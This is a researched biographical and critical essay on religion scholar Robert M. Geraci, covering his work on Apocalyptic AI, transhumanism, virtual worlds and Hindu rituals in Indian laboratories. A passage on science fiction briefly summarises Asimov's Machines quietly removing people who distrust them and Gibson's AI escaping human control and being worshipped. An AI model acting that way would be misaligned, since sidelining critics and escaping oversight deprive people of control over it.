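# The career and research of Robert M. Geraci, scholar of religion and artificial intelligence

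## Education, dissertation and teaching posts

Robert M. Geraci is an American scholar of religion who studies what roboticists, AI researchers, gamers and futurists hope technology will bring. Since autumn 2024 he has held the Knight Distinguished Chair for the Study of Religion and Culture at Knox College, a liberal arts college in Galesburg, Illinois. Before that he taught at Manhattan College, a Catholic institution in the Bronx that is now Manhattan University. Many biographical notes online still list him there.

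Geraci's field, religious studies, is the academic study of religions as human activity. Its scholars do not argue for or against the truth of what they study. The field is relevant to engineers because some of them write about matters usually left to religion, especially death. Three ideas recur in their writing. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer or robot so that the person survives the body's death.

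Whether such hopes count as religious depends on how religion is defined. Geraci (2020), in *A Hydra-Logical Approach*, borrows a definition from the historian of religion David Chidester, for whom religion is the "negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition requires no god and easily covers a person who expects to live on inside a machine. Geraci had been blunter in a July post on *worst news in robotics...ever* (2011), a page of his blog Apocalyptic AI, where he wrote that transhumanism is a religion and that nobody need take offence, since religion is a tool like any other. Many transhumanists do object. The philosopher Boris Rähme prefers to call the movement an ideology rather than a science or a religion. Much of this disagreement is about how broad the definition should be, and a reader who thinks a religion needs worship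 or shared rites will find less of it in robotics than Geraci does.

He also uses a looser term, enchantment, for making the world meaningful and purposeful, which he says people do with technology as well as religion. The idea appears in his old faculty profile, Manhattan College's *Robert Geraci*, and in a short biography from after his move to Illinois, AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci*. He wrote on the blog that he does not generally try to judge how likely the promises about machines are to come true.

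### Santa Barbara and the dissertation

Geraci earned a BA in Plan II Honors, a liberal arts programme at the University of Texas at Austin, in 1999. According to Knox College's *Knox Welcomes Seven New Tenure-Track Faculty Members* (2024), he then earned an MA in 2003 and a PhD in 2005, both in religious studies at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Geraci describes his choice of subject as mostly luck. He wanted to write a dissertation on religion, science and art, so he needed at least one of each. In TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, an interview from around the time of his first book, he says he chose Christianity because he knew a reasonable amount about it and robotics because he thought it would be fun to learn. For the art, he chose Survival Research Labs, a San Francisco group that stages destructive performances with large machines, and Wolfgang Laib, a German artist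 who makes quiet works from pollen, milk and beeswax.

Geraci then read books by roboticists. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 Hunger for Wholeness podcast episode, he recalls that they were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead, and that he found their books more religious than anything else he had read. One of them was Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who was not a Christian but filled his 1999 book *Robot* with biblical allusions. Anne Foerst and Anne Kull had already begun to discuss robots from the perspective of Christian theology. Geraci set the theological question aside and treated the engineers as people with a religion of their own.

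Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Robert M. Geraci*, an older biography, gives the dissertation's final title as *The cultural history of religions and the ethics of progress*, with a subtitle about how twentieth-century religion, science and art built "the human". Robots appear in neither the title nor the subtitle. Luck probably played a part only in Geraci's choice of robotics, because by then he had been looking for religious patterns in laboratories for some years.

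### Two early essays

Geraci published the first result in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, while he was still a graduate student. In *Laboratory Ritual*, Geraci (2002) argues that experiments work much as rituals do. He begins by observing that no scientist checks everything, and that each must accept theorems, techniques and results on the word of others. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, he calls this trust a kind of faith.

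The comparison with ritual comes from Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religions. Smith described ritual as a way of paying attention. People perform ordinary acts in a setting from which they have removed accident, and so show how things should go, knowing that they go differently outside. A laboratory fits this description fairly well. To learn what one factor does, an experimenter holds the others fixed, creating a situation that does not occur in nature. Galileo had to imagine motion without air resistance, which nobody around him had seen. Repetition also matters in both settings. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport traced the certainty of a liturgy to its unchanging form, and scientists trust a result more when repeated experiments produce it.

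Geraci then distinguishes accumulating knowledge from making it. Experiments accumulate facts about an artificial world, and people make knowledge when they work out what those facts mean for the untidy world outside it. He regards this interpretation as the creative part of science. He says that science and religion are parallel only in form, and that science asks different questions, uses different means and gets different answers.

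He is less cautious about history. The abstract opens by claiming that technical achievement in laboratories "requires" ritual formulations thousands of years old, but a similarity of form cannot establish that. Smith's description would also fit a courtroom or an athletics track. Geraci also gets the cosmological constant wrong when he uses it to show how preconceptions distort evidence. He writes that Einstein used it to adjust his data and not his theory, but the constant is a term in the equations of general relativity, so Einstein adjusted the theory. The essay contains no fieldwork and takes its accounts of laboratories from other people's books.

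In *Signaling Static*, Geraci (2005) asks why technology keeps getting better if nobody can step outside human perspectives and see the world as it is. The philosopher Karsten Harries answers that anyone who notices that their view is limited is already thinking past that limit, and that science continues this process until it reaches objectivity. Geraci rejects this answer and sides with the French philosopher Michel Serres, who holds that both things and observers consist of their relations. A bone can be a memorial to ancestors, a weapon or evidence for evolution, depending on what surrounds it, and on this view no bone exists apart from all such settings.

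Geraci next draws on information theory. In Claude Shannon's mathematics, an event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-eight event carries three. Geraci uses a non-mathematical version of the idea, taken from the philosopher of religion Mark C. Taylor, that the less probable a message is, the more it conveys. From Serres he adds that a signal stands out only against noise, and that one observer may later read as signal what another discarded as noise. He concludes that there is no pure signal, and by extension that no object can be completely understood, whether it is God, a painter's subject or a thing in a laboratory.

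Geraci finds the pattern in all three of the dissertation's fields, art, religion and science. Abstract painters tried to reach reality by removing figures, and Pop artists by leaving nothing beyond the image; Taylor thinks both attempts failed. The anthropologist Bruno Latour holds that believers who merely repeat a religious message fail to pass it on, because each telling has to make it new. He also holds that a single scientific image means nothing until it is placed in a series of other images and measurements. On Geraci's account, science advances by moving along such series and never reaches a final view of the object.

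The appeal to information theory is the weakest part of this. Shannon proved in 1948 that good encoding can make errors on a noisy channel arbitrarily rare, provided the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity. Noise therefore mainly limits how fast messages can be sent accurately, so Geraci's conclusion has to rest mainly on Serres's philosophy. He also leaves largely open what separates science from religion, saying in an endnote that part of the answer is where each directs attention and that the question is beyond the scope of the essay.

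### Manhattan College

The author's note to the 2005 essay already lists Geraci in his new post as assistant professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, and a December 2020 note in *Zygon* lists him as professor and chair. He became chair in 2017. Glebba (2017) explained in the student newspaper article *Geraci Takes Over Religious Studies Dept* that the dean nominates a candidate, whom the department accepts or rejects by secret ballot. Geraci told her that his own case "wasn't controversial". He succeeded Michele Saracino, who was chair from 2013 to 2017 according to Manhattan College's *Michele Saracino appointed the new Associate Dean of the Kakos School* (2024). While on the Manhattan faculty, he also spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon and two Fulbright periods in Bangalore.

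Manhattan College lists him as teaching an introduction to the nature and experience of religion, and courses on Gnosticism (a family of early religious movements that sought salvation through hidden knowledge), contemporary art, science, the body, and fantasy and science fiction. In a 2011 post on the blog, he wrote that colleges should help students become citizens rather than be places that lead to jobs, and that reading, writing and critical thinking serve citizenship first and employment second. In the same post, he also defended tenure as a protection for inquiry against political attack.

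### The hydra

*A Hydra-Logical Approach*, written while he was chair, is his fullest statement of method. It criticizes attempts to classify the ways religion and science relate. Nineteenth-century writers, John William Draper most firmly, had described the two as enemies. In reply, the scholar Ian Barbour proposed four possible relationships: conflict, independence, dialogue and integration. Others added to the list. Geraci accepts that Barbour's scheme improved on the idea of constant conflict and is still useful in teaching, but he thinks real cases do not stay within single categories. The historians John Hedley Brooke and Geoffrey Cantor had already shown this through biographies, in which a person's religion and science may clash at one time of life and agree at another.

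Intelligent Design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer, is one of his awkward cases. It tries to integrate religion with science, which was the outcome Barbour favoured, but Barbour would hardly have welcomed it.

Geraci compares religion, science and technology to the heads of a hydra instead of sorting their relations into types. The heads share one body and may cooperate, fight or ignore each other. If a scholar cuts one off to simplify the picture, for example by discussing the ethics of AI without its enthusiasts' religious rhetoric, it will grow back. Geraci applies the image to robotics and to the response to climate change. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori writes books on Buddhism as an engineer and lay believer, and thinks a secular robot-design contest can give its entrants Zen experiences without their noticing. Among American evangelicals, the response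 to climate change involves more than conflict between religion and science. In a 2015 Pew survey, only 28 per cent of them blamed climate change mainly on people burning fossil fuels, but some evangelical congregations recycle and plant organic gardens as care for creation, and some of the resistance to climate science comes from a separate fight over teaching evolution.

Geraci anticipates the objection that his hydra is only a container for the old categories, since he too speaks of conflict and cooperation. He answers that scholars must describe what happens without deciding beforehand which relations they can find. This is sound advice, but it doesn't explain how to tell one hydra from another, and Geraci himself wonders whether Japanese robotics is a second hydra or more heads on the first. It is also unclear how anyone would compare cases without some categories. Another of his complaints,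 which he takes from Cantor and Chris Kenny, seems stronger. It is that the typologies treat religion as a matter of belief, and so work poorly for traditions in which ritual or belonging matters more.

### The move to Knox

Knox advertised its chair in 2023. On 19 January 2024 Manhattan College announced that it was ending 20 majors and minors, including the religious studies major. Cardinal reported in *20 Majors and Minors Eliminated Following Sweeping Faculty Layoffs* that the college had already dismissed 23 more faculty members, 19 of them tenured, bringing total losses to 63 people, over a quarter of the faculty. The National Catholic Reporter counted 62 positions lost through layoffs and buyouts. It also reported that 89 per cent of the 147 professors who voted had declared no confidence in the college's president, Milo Riverso. The chairman of the trustees, Stephen Squeri, defended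 the cuts as necessary to the college's long-term finances.

Neither report mentions Geraci. In his own notice of the move, in AbeBooks' *Robert M. Geraci*, he writes that he had spent some years in New York and was off to Illinois, but he gives no reason. The reason is not clear from the dates either. The Knox post was open before the January announcement, but Riverso had already written to faculty leaders in October 2023 about the need to eliminate programmes. Manhattan College's 2024–25 faculty list, *Faculty/Senate*, still included Geraci as a professor with no end date, although he was teaching at Knox by then.

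Knox College lists his teaching interests as religion and culture, South Asian religions, and methods. He brought a new course on South Asian religions to the college and has since taught one on existential risk, meaning dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. When he arrived, he said he looked forward to having students from computer science and sculpture in the same room. He has also returned to working with artists, photographing the college's annual prairie burn for an exhibition with the British-based artist Michael Takeo Magruder. The burn is a deliberate fire that keeps the grassland from turning into woods.

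## Research on roboticists and virtual worlds, 2006 to 2014

Geraci built his first large project around robotics, one of the three subjects of his dissertation. He used the name Apocalyptic AI for predictions in popular science books, chiefly those of Moravec and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men predicted the Singularity and mind uploading. Geraci argues that these predictions have the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world.

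### Japan and science fiction

Geraci began by comparing the West and Japan in "Spiritual Robots", a 2006 essay in *Theology and Science*. He wrote that Western researchers with apocalyptic hopes think only the mind matters to being human. An uploaded mind would still need a computer to house it, he argued, but this new body would have nothing human about it. He called this result "misembodiment". Ali (2019) quotes the passage while critiquing Geraci's work in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*.

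Japan offered a contrast, and Geraci (2010) reviewed the evidence again in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. In Shinto, a spiritual power called kami can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in gods. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots, and workers brought flowers. Some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built in 1928 to celebrate the emperor's accession. Mori, the Buddhist roboticist, wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci thinks such ideas help Japanese people welcome robots into public life.

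Geraci took much of this from popular books about Japanese robotics. Few Japanese people call themselves Shintoists, but he cites the scholar Ian Reader, who holds that people in Japan absorb religious ideas without recognizing them as religious. Reader may be right, but his view makes Geraci's claim hard to test, because a roboticist's denial of religious influence no longer counts against it. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the subject needed considerably more data.

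Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, joined a dispute about how people react to Cog, a humanoid robot torso built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory. Foerst, the laboratory's resident theologian for much of the 1990s, had suggested that people feel both fear and fascination in front of it. Mary Gerhart and Allan Melvin Russell replied that she had no evidence. They also disliked how her suggestion echoed Rudolf Otto, a German theologian who in 1917 described the encounter with God as a mixture of dread and attraction. They said that nobody feels that way about R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*.

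Geraci agreed about the evidence and looked for some in films and novels. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, computers called the Machines manage the world economy for everyone's benefit and quietly remove people who distrust them from positions of responsibility. One character calls this horrible, another calls it wonderful, and Geraci agrees with both. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* trilogy, an AI escapes human control and splits into several personalities, which take the names of Vodou gods and reward their worshippers. Foerst had described a line of creation from God to people to machines. In Geraci's examples, machines take God's place, which he thinks is a problem for Christian theologians.

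He sensibly doesn't say that all science fiction works like this, and he notes that fictional robots, unlike Otto's God, never become entirely trustworthy. But the abstract offers the stories as "empirical support" for Foerst's claim about people facing actual robots, and a novel can't provide such evidence. Geraci later explained the pattern better in a reply to a reader on TheoFantastique, writing that it reveals more about "our speculative lives" than about our practical ones. In the same reply, he said that he was agnostic about gods, and that machines could in theory become persons and would then probably have religious beliefs.

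### A summer at Carnegie Mellon

Geraci spent the summer of 2007 as a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh. Moravec had already retired from the university. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that he emailed Moravec to ask for a conversation, and Moravec answered that he was too busy making it happen. A colleague of Moravec's advised Geraci to go to Moravec's workplace at eleven at night, because Moravec worked all the time and would talk forever once he started. Geraci, who was raised in Texas, felt that he shouldn't visit someone who had said he was busy, so he stayed away. He says he might approach it differently today.

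Geraci therefore bases his reading of Moravec on the books, without an interview. He believes Moravec used religious language deliberately without necessarily seeing himself as religious. He thinks Kurzweil, who has spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations, was probably more comfortable with the comparison to religion.

During Geraci's stay, many people at the institute told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec and had read his *Mind Children* (1988). Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, but quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci found it odd that such familiar ideas were so little discussed. The most likely explanation is that they make no difference to the work, and Geraci himself says that Western robotics research mostly does not and cannot depend on them.

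He also surveyed robot hobbyists through robots.net and other outlets. Thirty per cent of respondents had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. People who volunteer for a robotics survey are probably keener than most, and some of them may have read Kurzweil without believing him.

### The apocalyptic argument

In *Apocalyptic AI*, an article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, Geraci (2008) argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books have certain features common to ancient apocalyptic texts, such as the Book of Revelation and the Jewish works 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. Since both men wrote in a culture full of Christian ideas, he concludes that they inherited the pattern, although they had rejected its God. He expanded the comparison into a book two years later.

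The article names three features: alienation within the present world, desire for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. In the 2010 essay, Geraci also stresses that believers regard the outcome as certain and near.

| Feature | Ancient texts | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Death destroys what a mind has learned | Protein-based brains will never think as well as machines |
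| New world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Robots spread through space and leave a world of thought behind them | "Dumb" matter across the universe becomes intelligent |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Minds move into machines | Minds move into machines and later need only virtual bodies |
| Certainty | God has ordained it | Evolution and faster computers lead there | A "Law of Accelerating Returns" makes progress exponential |

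One example of the match is Moravec's treatment of death in *Mind Children*, where he calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of dying. He proposes copying the mind into a machine, and he expects future minds with enough computing power to simulate the dead so exactly that they live again. Geraci counts Paul's letters among the apocalyptic sources, and the closest counterpart is in 1 Corinthians 15, where Paul writes that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, so the dead will rise imperishable and the living will be changed. Paul and Moravec both see the present body as an obstacle and expect a different body to replace it, for the dead as well as the living. Both also have to explain why the new person is the same as the old one. Paul compares the old body to a seed and the new one to the plant, while Moravec says that a person is a pattern in the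 brain, so a faithful copy is as good as the original.

The match is incomplete. Paul calls sin the sting of death and says that God brings about the change. Moravec's account contains no sin and no last judgement, which is a large part of Revelation. Other writers on Geraci's list fit less well. He notes that the British engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci can allow such differences because his claim is about structure, but each one makes a common ancestry slightly less certain.

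### Prestige and funding

Geraci thinks the promise of salvation gives these books cultural authority, and that this authority extends to the people who fund research. His best evidence concerns two officials at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited the papers of a 2001 conference that the foundation helped sponsor, and argued that improving human performance should be a national priority. Bainbridge was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible.

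His other cases vary in strength. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. He doesn't separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the other advocates. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation above 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity, which most of the contributors thought very distant or impossible. Geraci still counts the report as a sign of the movement's importance because the editors found the topic worth debating. By that measure, hostile attention counts as much as support. Singularity University is a clearer success. Kurzweil helped to found it at a NASA site in California with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

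In its description of Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Oxford University Press credits these ideas with helping the NSF to prioritize robotics and AI research. In an essay from the same year, Geraci identifies people at the NSF who believed in them, but he does not identify any funding decision that depended on their beliefs.

### Objections

Resemblance alone cannot show where an idea came from. People in cultures without apocalyptic scriptures have also tried to avoid death, and several Chinese emperors took elixirs for that purpose. An engineer can also arrive at the idea of mind uploading from the nonreligious premise that the brain is a kind of computer. Most of the *Spectrum* contributors accepted that premise but rejected Kurzweil's timetable. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, but he thinks it is clear in hindsight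 that one descends from the other.

Geraci has also named other causes of transhumanist hopes. In the 2026 podcast he traces them partly to horror at the two world wars. In *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination*, Geraci (2012) writes that all human beings desire to grow beyond themselves and that this desire is at the core of transhumanism. A desire that everyone has need not come from Christianity. Moravec's biblical allusions are better evidence of a Christian origin, though they show the source of his language more clearly than that of his hopes.

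Geraci's broad definition of religion causes a related difficulty. Introducing a 2019 symposium on AI and apocalypticism in *Zygon*, Geraci and Robinson write that scientists and entrepreneurs who advocate a future of cyborgs and uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". By that definition, Moravec is doing religious work whether or not his books resemble Revelation. Kurzweil supports Geraci's case better than the transhumanists who reject the religious label, because he has called his own work a "spiritual quest" and referred to the need for a new religion.

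None of this shows whether the predictions will come true, a question Geraci sets aside both in the 2012 essay and on his blog. He goes too far when he adds that the promises cannot be analysed empirically and that only their fulfilment could test them. Researchers can check parts of them much earlier, such as how quickly computing gets cheaper or how much of a small animal's brain a computer can reproduce.

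Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on Geraci's 2008 article to compare warnings of AI catastrophe with biblical prophecy, and concludes that the likeness makes the warnings less of a concern for policy. Geraci avoids that conclusion, and it does not follow from the likeness. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But most of those predictions came from religious traditions, whereas the case for AI risk consists of claims about how machines would behave and has to be judged on those claims.

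Ali objects that Geraci leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks whom "our" includes, and answers that the Apocalyptic AI community is overwhelmingly white, male and Western. Ali also finds too little about Islam. Several historians place the medieval monk Joachim of Fiore among the ancestors of technological utopianism, and Joachim identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Geraci discusses neither Joachim nor who the Antichrist was supposed to be. These are real omissions. It is much harder to establish Ali's larger claim, that Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk together serve as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance. Who belongs to a group does not show what purpose its ideas serve, and a lineage from the Crusades to Kurzweil has the same weakness as Geraci's own. Ali's essay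 appeared in the symposium that Geraci helped to introduce. Ali acknowledges that Geraci had by then written about Japan and Hinduism.

### Virtual worlds

Geraci (2010) devoted a chapter of his Oxford book, *Apocalyptic AI*, to people who wanted to upload their minds and were already spending much of their time in Second Life, an online world where residents make their own buildings, clothes and bodies. Soon afterwards he attended an academic conference held inside World of Warcraft, a fantasy game in which players join guilds and fight monsters, and began drafting a book on both worlds. He described this in a 2014 Manhattan College interview, *Professor Investigates Connection Between Virtual Worlds in Video Games and Religion*.

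He also applied to the NSF, which awarded $105,518 under grant 1144028 for a project called "Virtually Meaningful" that ran from August 2011 to July 2014, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The programme officer was William Bainbridge, whom Geraci had described in print the year before as a believer in Apocalyptic AI who held a powerful position in government.

The money paid for undergraduate researchers, and their work went beyond the two worlds in the book. The final report covers *Guild Wars*, *Requiem*, *DayZ* and *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. The students played the games and interviewed and surveyed players. *Guild Wars* players recognized that how characters die in the game affected how they learned and formed communities. Players of the *Star Wars* game used its plot to think about real politics, and reflected on and rejected torture and collateral damage in real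 war. Geraci and Nat Recine, a civil engineering student, published the *Star Wars* research in *Games and Culture* in 2014. The report also claims "clear and substantive gains" in emotional well-being for players of horror games. It gives no sample sizes, and without a comparison group, surveys and interviews can show only that players felt better.

For the 2012 essay on games and transhumanism, Geraci interviewed designers, players and transhumanists, and sent a small survey to two transhumanist mailing lists. Fifty-one per cent of respondents liked the idea of uploading their minds into World of Warcraft or something similar. Edward Castronova had earlier found that 22 per cent of EverQuest players would live in the game's world if they could, but the figures are not comparable because Geraci surveyed transhumanists who were already interested in games. His interviews are more informative.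 Sheldon Pacotti, lead writer of the game Deus Ex, told him that all games could count as transhumanist because they give players powers they lack in ordinary life, such as Mario's double jump. Geraci takes this as support, but a definition that covers all games leaves transhumanism with very little content.

*Virtually Sacred* (2014) combines surveys and interviews with long ethnographic participation in Second Life and World of Warcraft. Geraci's main conclusions are that virtual worlds give people new places to practise old religions and let them build meaningful lives without a traditional religious community. Most of the evidence for the first conclusion comes from Second Life, where Christians met in a replica of Narnia to discuss C. S. Lewis, and a virtual hajj let non-Muslims perform the rites of a pilgrimage whose real site is closed to them. World of Warcraft has little explicit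 worship, but Geraci argues that its guilds, moral choices and heroic story can do some of what a religion does.

Geraci calls such virtual worlds "authentic fakes", a term he takes from Chidester for something that provides what religions provide without being a religion. Prisco (2014), in *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci*, quotes the test: a virtual world may offer transcendence or meaning, encourage community and ethics, or hold out a path to immortality. Meeting any one of these criteria is enough, so a football club that encourages community and ethics would also pass.

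The *University Bookman*, a conservative book review, published several responses to *Virtually Sacred*. Holmes admired the chapters on myth, in which Geraci argues that players live through a heroic story while readers only follow one. He wanted more theology, and pointed out that Catholic liberation theologians use "praxis" for action in the physical world, while Geraci applies it to a game. This objection has limited force because Geraci was studying what players do, not what theologians should approve of. Neither Holmes nor his fellow reviewer Kevin Schut reports how many people Geraci surveyed.

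Schut agreed with the main thesis of *Virtually Sacred* and praised its range of methods, though he wished it had used the surveys with more nuance. His main complaint was that the book has heroes and villains. Geraci writes warmly of groups that welcome every creed and of a Christian who built a virtual mosque for a Muslim friend. He is cooler towards Lifechurch.tv, a ministry that simply tried to reproduce its physical churches online. Schut saw in this an unstated preference for personal, undogmatic religion. He also thought that Geraci's interest in change led him to neglect what believers keep the same when they go online, though he allowed that it was probably unfair to ask this of one book.

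## Research in Bangalore and the books on India

For his next large project, Geraci went from mostly Christian America to Bangalore, the centre of India's software industry, where most of the scientists and engineers he met were Hindus. He made two long stays there on Fulbright-Nehru awards, which the American and Indian governments fund jointly.

Geraci's first stay ran from December 2012 to May 2013, and the Indian Institute of Science, one of the country's leading research universities, hosted him. Knox College gives the project's title as "Technically Religious: The Role of Religion in Indian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". He did ethnographic fieldwork, and in an article for the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR) he says that he interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers from universities, industry and hacker culture. When he invited them to talk, dozens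 answered that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India. Much of what he learned concerned research funding, foreign travel and the education system, but he also heard about rituals in laboratories, which became the best-documented part of his Indian research.

### Worship of the machines

Ayudha Puja is a Hindu festival in which people honour their tools and machines. It falls in September or October, so during his first stay Geraci could ask about it but not attend. Renny Thomas, an Indian anthropologist, had done a year of fieldwork at the same institute in 2012 and taken part in the festival. In October 2016 he and Geraci went to several departments' celebrations together, with a grant from the American Academy of Religion. *Religious Rites and Scientific Communities* (Thomas and Geraci 2018) draws on both men's fieldwork.

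The technical and office staff do most of the preparation. They clean the workshops, hang garlands on the machines, dab them with sandalwood paste or vermilion, and draw chalk patterns at the doors. They set up an altar with pictures of gods such as Ganesha, Saraswati and Lakshmi. Students, researchers and professors then gather, often standing with others of their own rank. A Brahmin priest or a member of staff chants Sanskrit verses for ten to fifteen minutes, offers food to the gods, and carries a flame among the guests, who wave its smoke onto themselves. Everyone receives some of the blessed food, usually sweets. The ceremony takes less than half an hour. Afterwards the workshops generally close for two days because many of the mechanics think it unlucky to touch the tools, though one materials scientist resented losing even one day.

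One professor estimated that 80 per cent of the institute takes part. An atheist told the researchers he went to support the workshop staff and eat the food, and a Catholic scientist joined only to please Hindu colleagues. The Materials Science Department holds the ceremony in a hallway because its machinery is too sensitive for a ritual nearby.

In a popular account on the website of AI and Faith, a group concerned with religion and AI ethics, Geraci writes that science, technology and religion overlap in the festival "to become a single practice". His own observations suggest a looser connection, in which science and religion at the institute involve the same room and the same people, but mostly at different times. The priest addresses no prayers to the machines, and most guests ignore them, except to lean on them or put down their sweets. Experiments stop during the ritual and often for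 two days after it.

### Religion or culture

Most of the scientists called the festival Hindu and religious, but a substantial number insisted that it was only cultural. One physicist said that the cultural side of Ayudha Puja should be promoted and carefully kept separate from religion. Thomas and Geraci argue that calling the festival cultural has a political effect. If it is simply Indian culture, a secular institute can host it and anyone can attend, and the presence of Christians, Muslims and foreigners seems to confirm that it isn't especially Hindu. They say this makes Brahminical Hinduism, the priestly tradition of the highest castes, the normal background of scientific life.

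The setting supports them. Brahmins are so numerous at the institute that critics call it the "Iyer-Iyengar Institute of Science", after two Tamil Brahmin communities. The institute closes for Ayudha Puja but does not substantively recognize Christmas or Eid, which only Christian and Muslim scientists celebrate there. Because a priest chants to Hindu gods at the festival, the case for calling it religious is also much stronger than the case for calling Moravec's robotics religious. Thomas and Geraci hardly need Chidester's broad definition of religion here, though they use it again.

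Their explanation of why some scientists prefer the word "culture" is less convincing. They say that these scientists associate religion with the home and the temple, and so need another name for a ritual at work. But one of their interviewees, a well-known chemist, also described the rituals in his home and his visits to temples as "cultural and related to family". The physicist who wanted to promote Ayudha Puja said the same of Ganesha's birthday. The workplace can't be the reason people like these prefer "culture". They may think of religion as a matter of doctrine, which would make the English word a poor fit for much of what they do, and all the interviews were in English.

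Geraci later treated the festival as a way to integrate outsiders in "Religious Ritual in Scientific Spaces", a 2019 article in *Science, Technology & Human Values*. This is compatible with the argument about politics, since a ritual can make newcomers welcome and also teach them whose customs count as normal. Older evidence that the festival brings people together comes from the anthropologist Robert S. Anderson, who watched it at a physics institute in Mumbai in 1967. He described Christians and Muslims enjoying it, and people who normally kept apart having light-hearted exchanges.

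It is harder to tell how non-Hindus feel about the festival. David Gosling, using data from the 1970s, reported that discomfort was common among Christians and Muslims. Thomas and Geraci reply that their newer fieldwork contradicts Gosling, and that non-Hindus are uncomfortable no more often than Hindus. They do not say how many non-Hindus they interviewed. A junior researcher from a minority might also hesitate to complain to a visiting scholar about a festival that the head of department hosts. Thomas and Geraci acknowledge part of the problem when they ask whether the festival's inclusiveness also silences some of the people it includes.

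### *Temples of Modernity*

Geraci's book from the first stay, *Temples of Modernity* (2018), makes the festival part of a wider argument. The New Books Network page for a podcast interview about the book lists its main claims: that a mixture of religion, science and technology has supported Indian nationalism since before independence, that Hindu images and rituals still matter in elite laboratories, and that transhumanist ideas are now spreading in India.

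The argument about nationalism begins under British rule. The British justified their rule partly by their technical superiority, and some Indians replied that ancient texts showed their ancestors had already possessed advanced technology. Others hoped science would save the nation and treated research as a kind of religious work. The physicist J. C. Bose, for example, began studying plants because he believed that all matter shows essential characteristics of life, a view he connected with Hindu philosophy. The political psychologist Ashis Nandy thinks Bose's work helped a colonized people keep some self-respect.

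Geraci found that both ideas survive. He had met the belief in ancient technology during his fieldwork, so he was not surprised when Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted it in public in 2014. The philosopher Meera Nanda strongly criticizes attempts to reconcile modern science with Hindu tradition because she thinks they typically help Hindu nationalists attack secular government and thought. Geraci and Thomas take her warning seriously in their article. They write that calling Ayudha Puja "culture" cannot be separated from Hindu nationalism, but concede that the festival has so far stayed largely outside nationalist politics.

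The evidence about transhumanism is weaker. Geraci reports that most Indian scientists reject mind uploading, though young Indians are asking about it. He still concludes that India is "poised to make substantial contributions" to the transhumanist blend of technology and religion. Young people's curiosity is weak support for that forecast, especially when their teachers are unconvinced.

In an endorsement that the publisher prints with the book, Willem B. Drees calls it an occasion to rethink assumptions about modernity and secularization. Drees edited *Zygon* from 2008 to 2018 and published several of Geraci's essays there, so this is a friendly verdict. Reading Religion's page on *Temples of Modernity* lists a forthcoming review by Syed Mustafa Ali, who had criticized Geraci's neglect of race.

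### From one city to India

Geraci warns in his ISSR article that his observations cannot easily be extended to all Indians or all Hindus. This warning applies more to some of his claims than to others. He also says he found nothing unique to India, and describes his findings as "local versions of global trends".

Other researchers have reported rituals in Indian laboratories outside Bangalore, including Anderson in Mumbai. Anjali Roy has described scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, in eastern India, celebrating several Hindu festivals on campus, one of them led by the institute's director. In *Religious Rituals and Scientific Laboratories*, Thomas also reports rituals at the national space agency. Such rituals are probably common in Indian science.

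Ayudha Puja is a government holiday only in Karnataka, the state around Bangalore, and the scientists who explained it to Thomas and Geraci worked at an elite institute with an unusually large number of Brahmins. People at a university with few Brahmins, or at a factory in the north, might well explain the meaning of the rituals differently. Bangalore's technology industry also makes it one of the most likely places in India to find people who have read Kurzweil, so interest in transhumanism there is weak evidence of interest elsewhere in the country.

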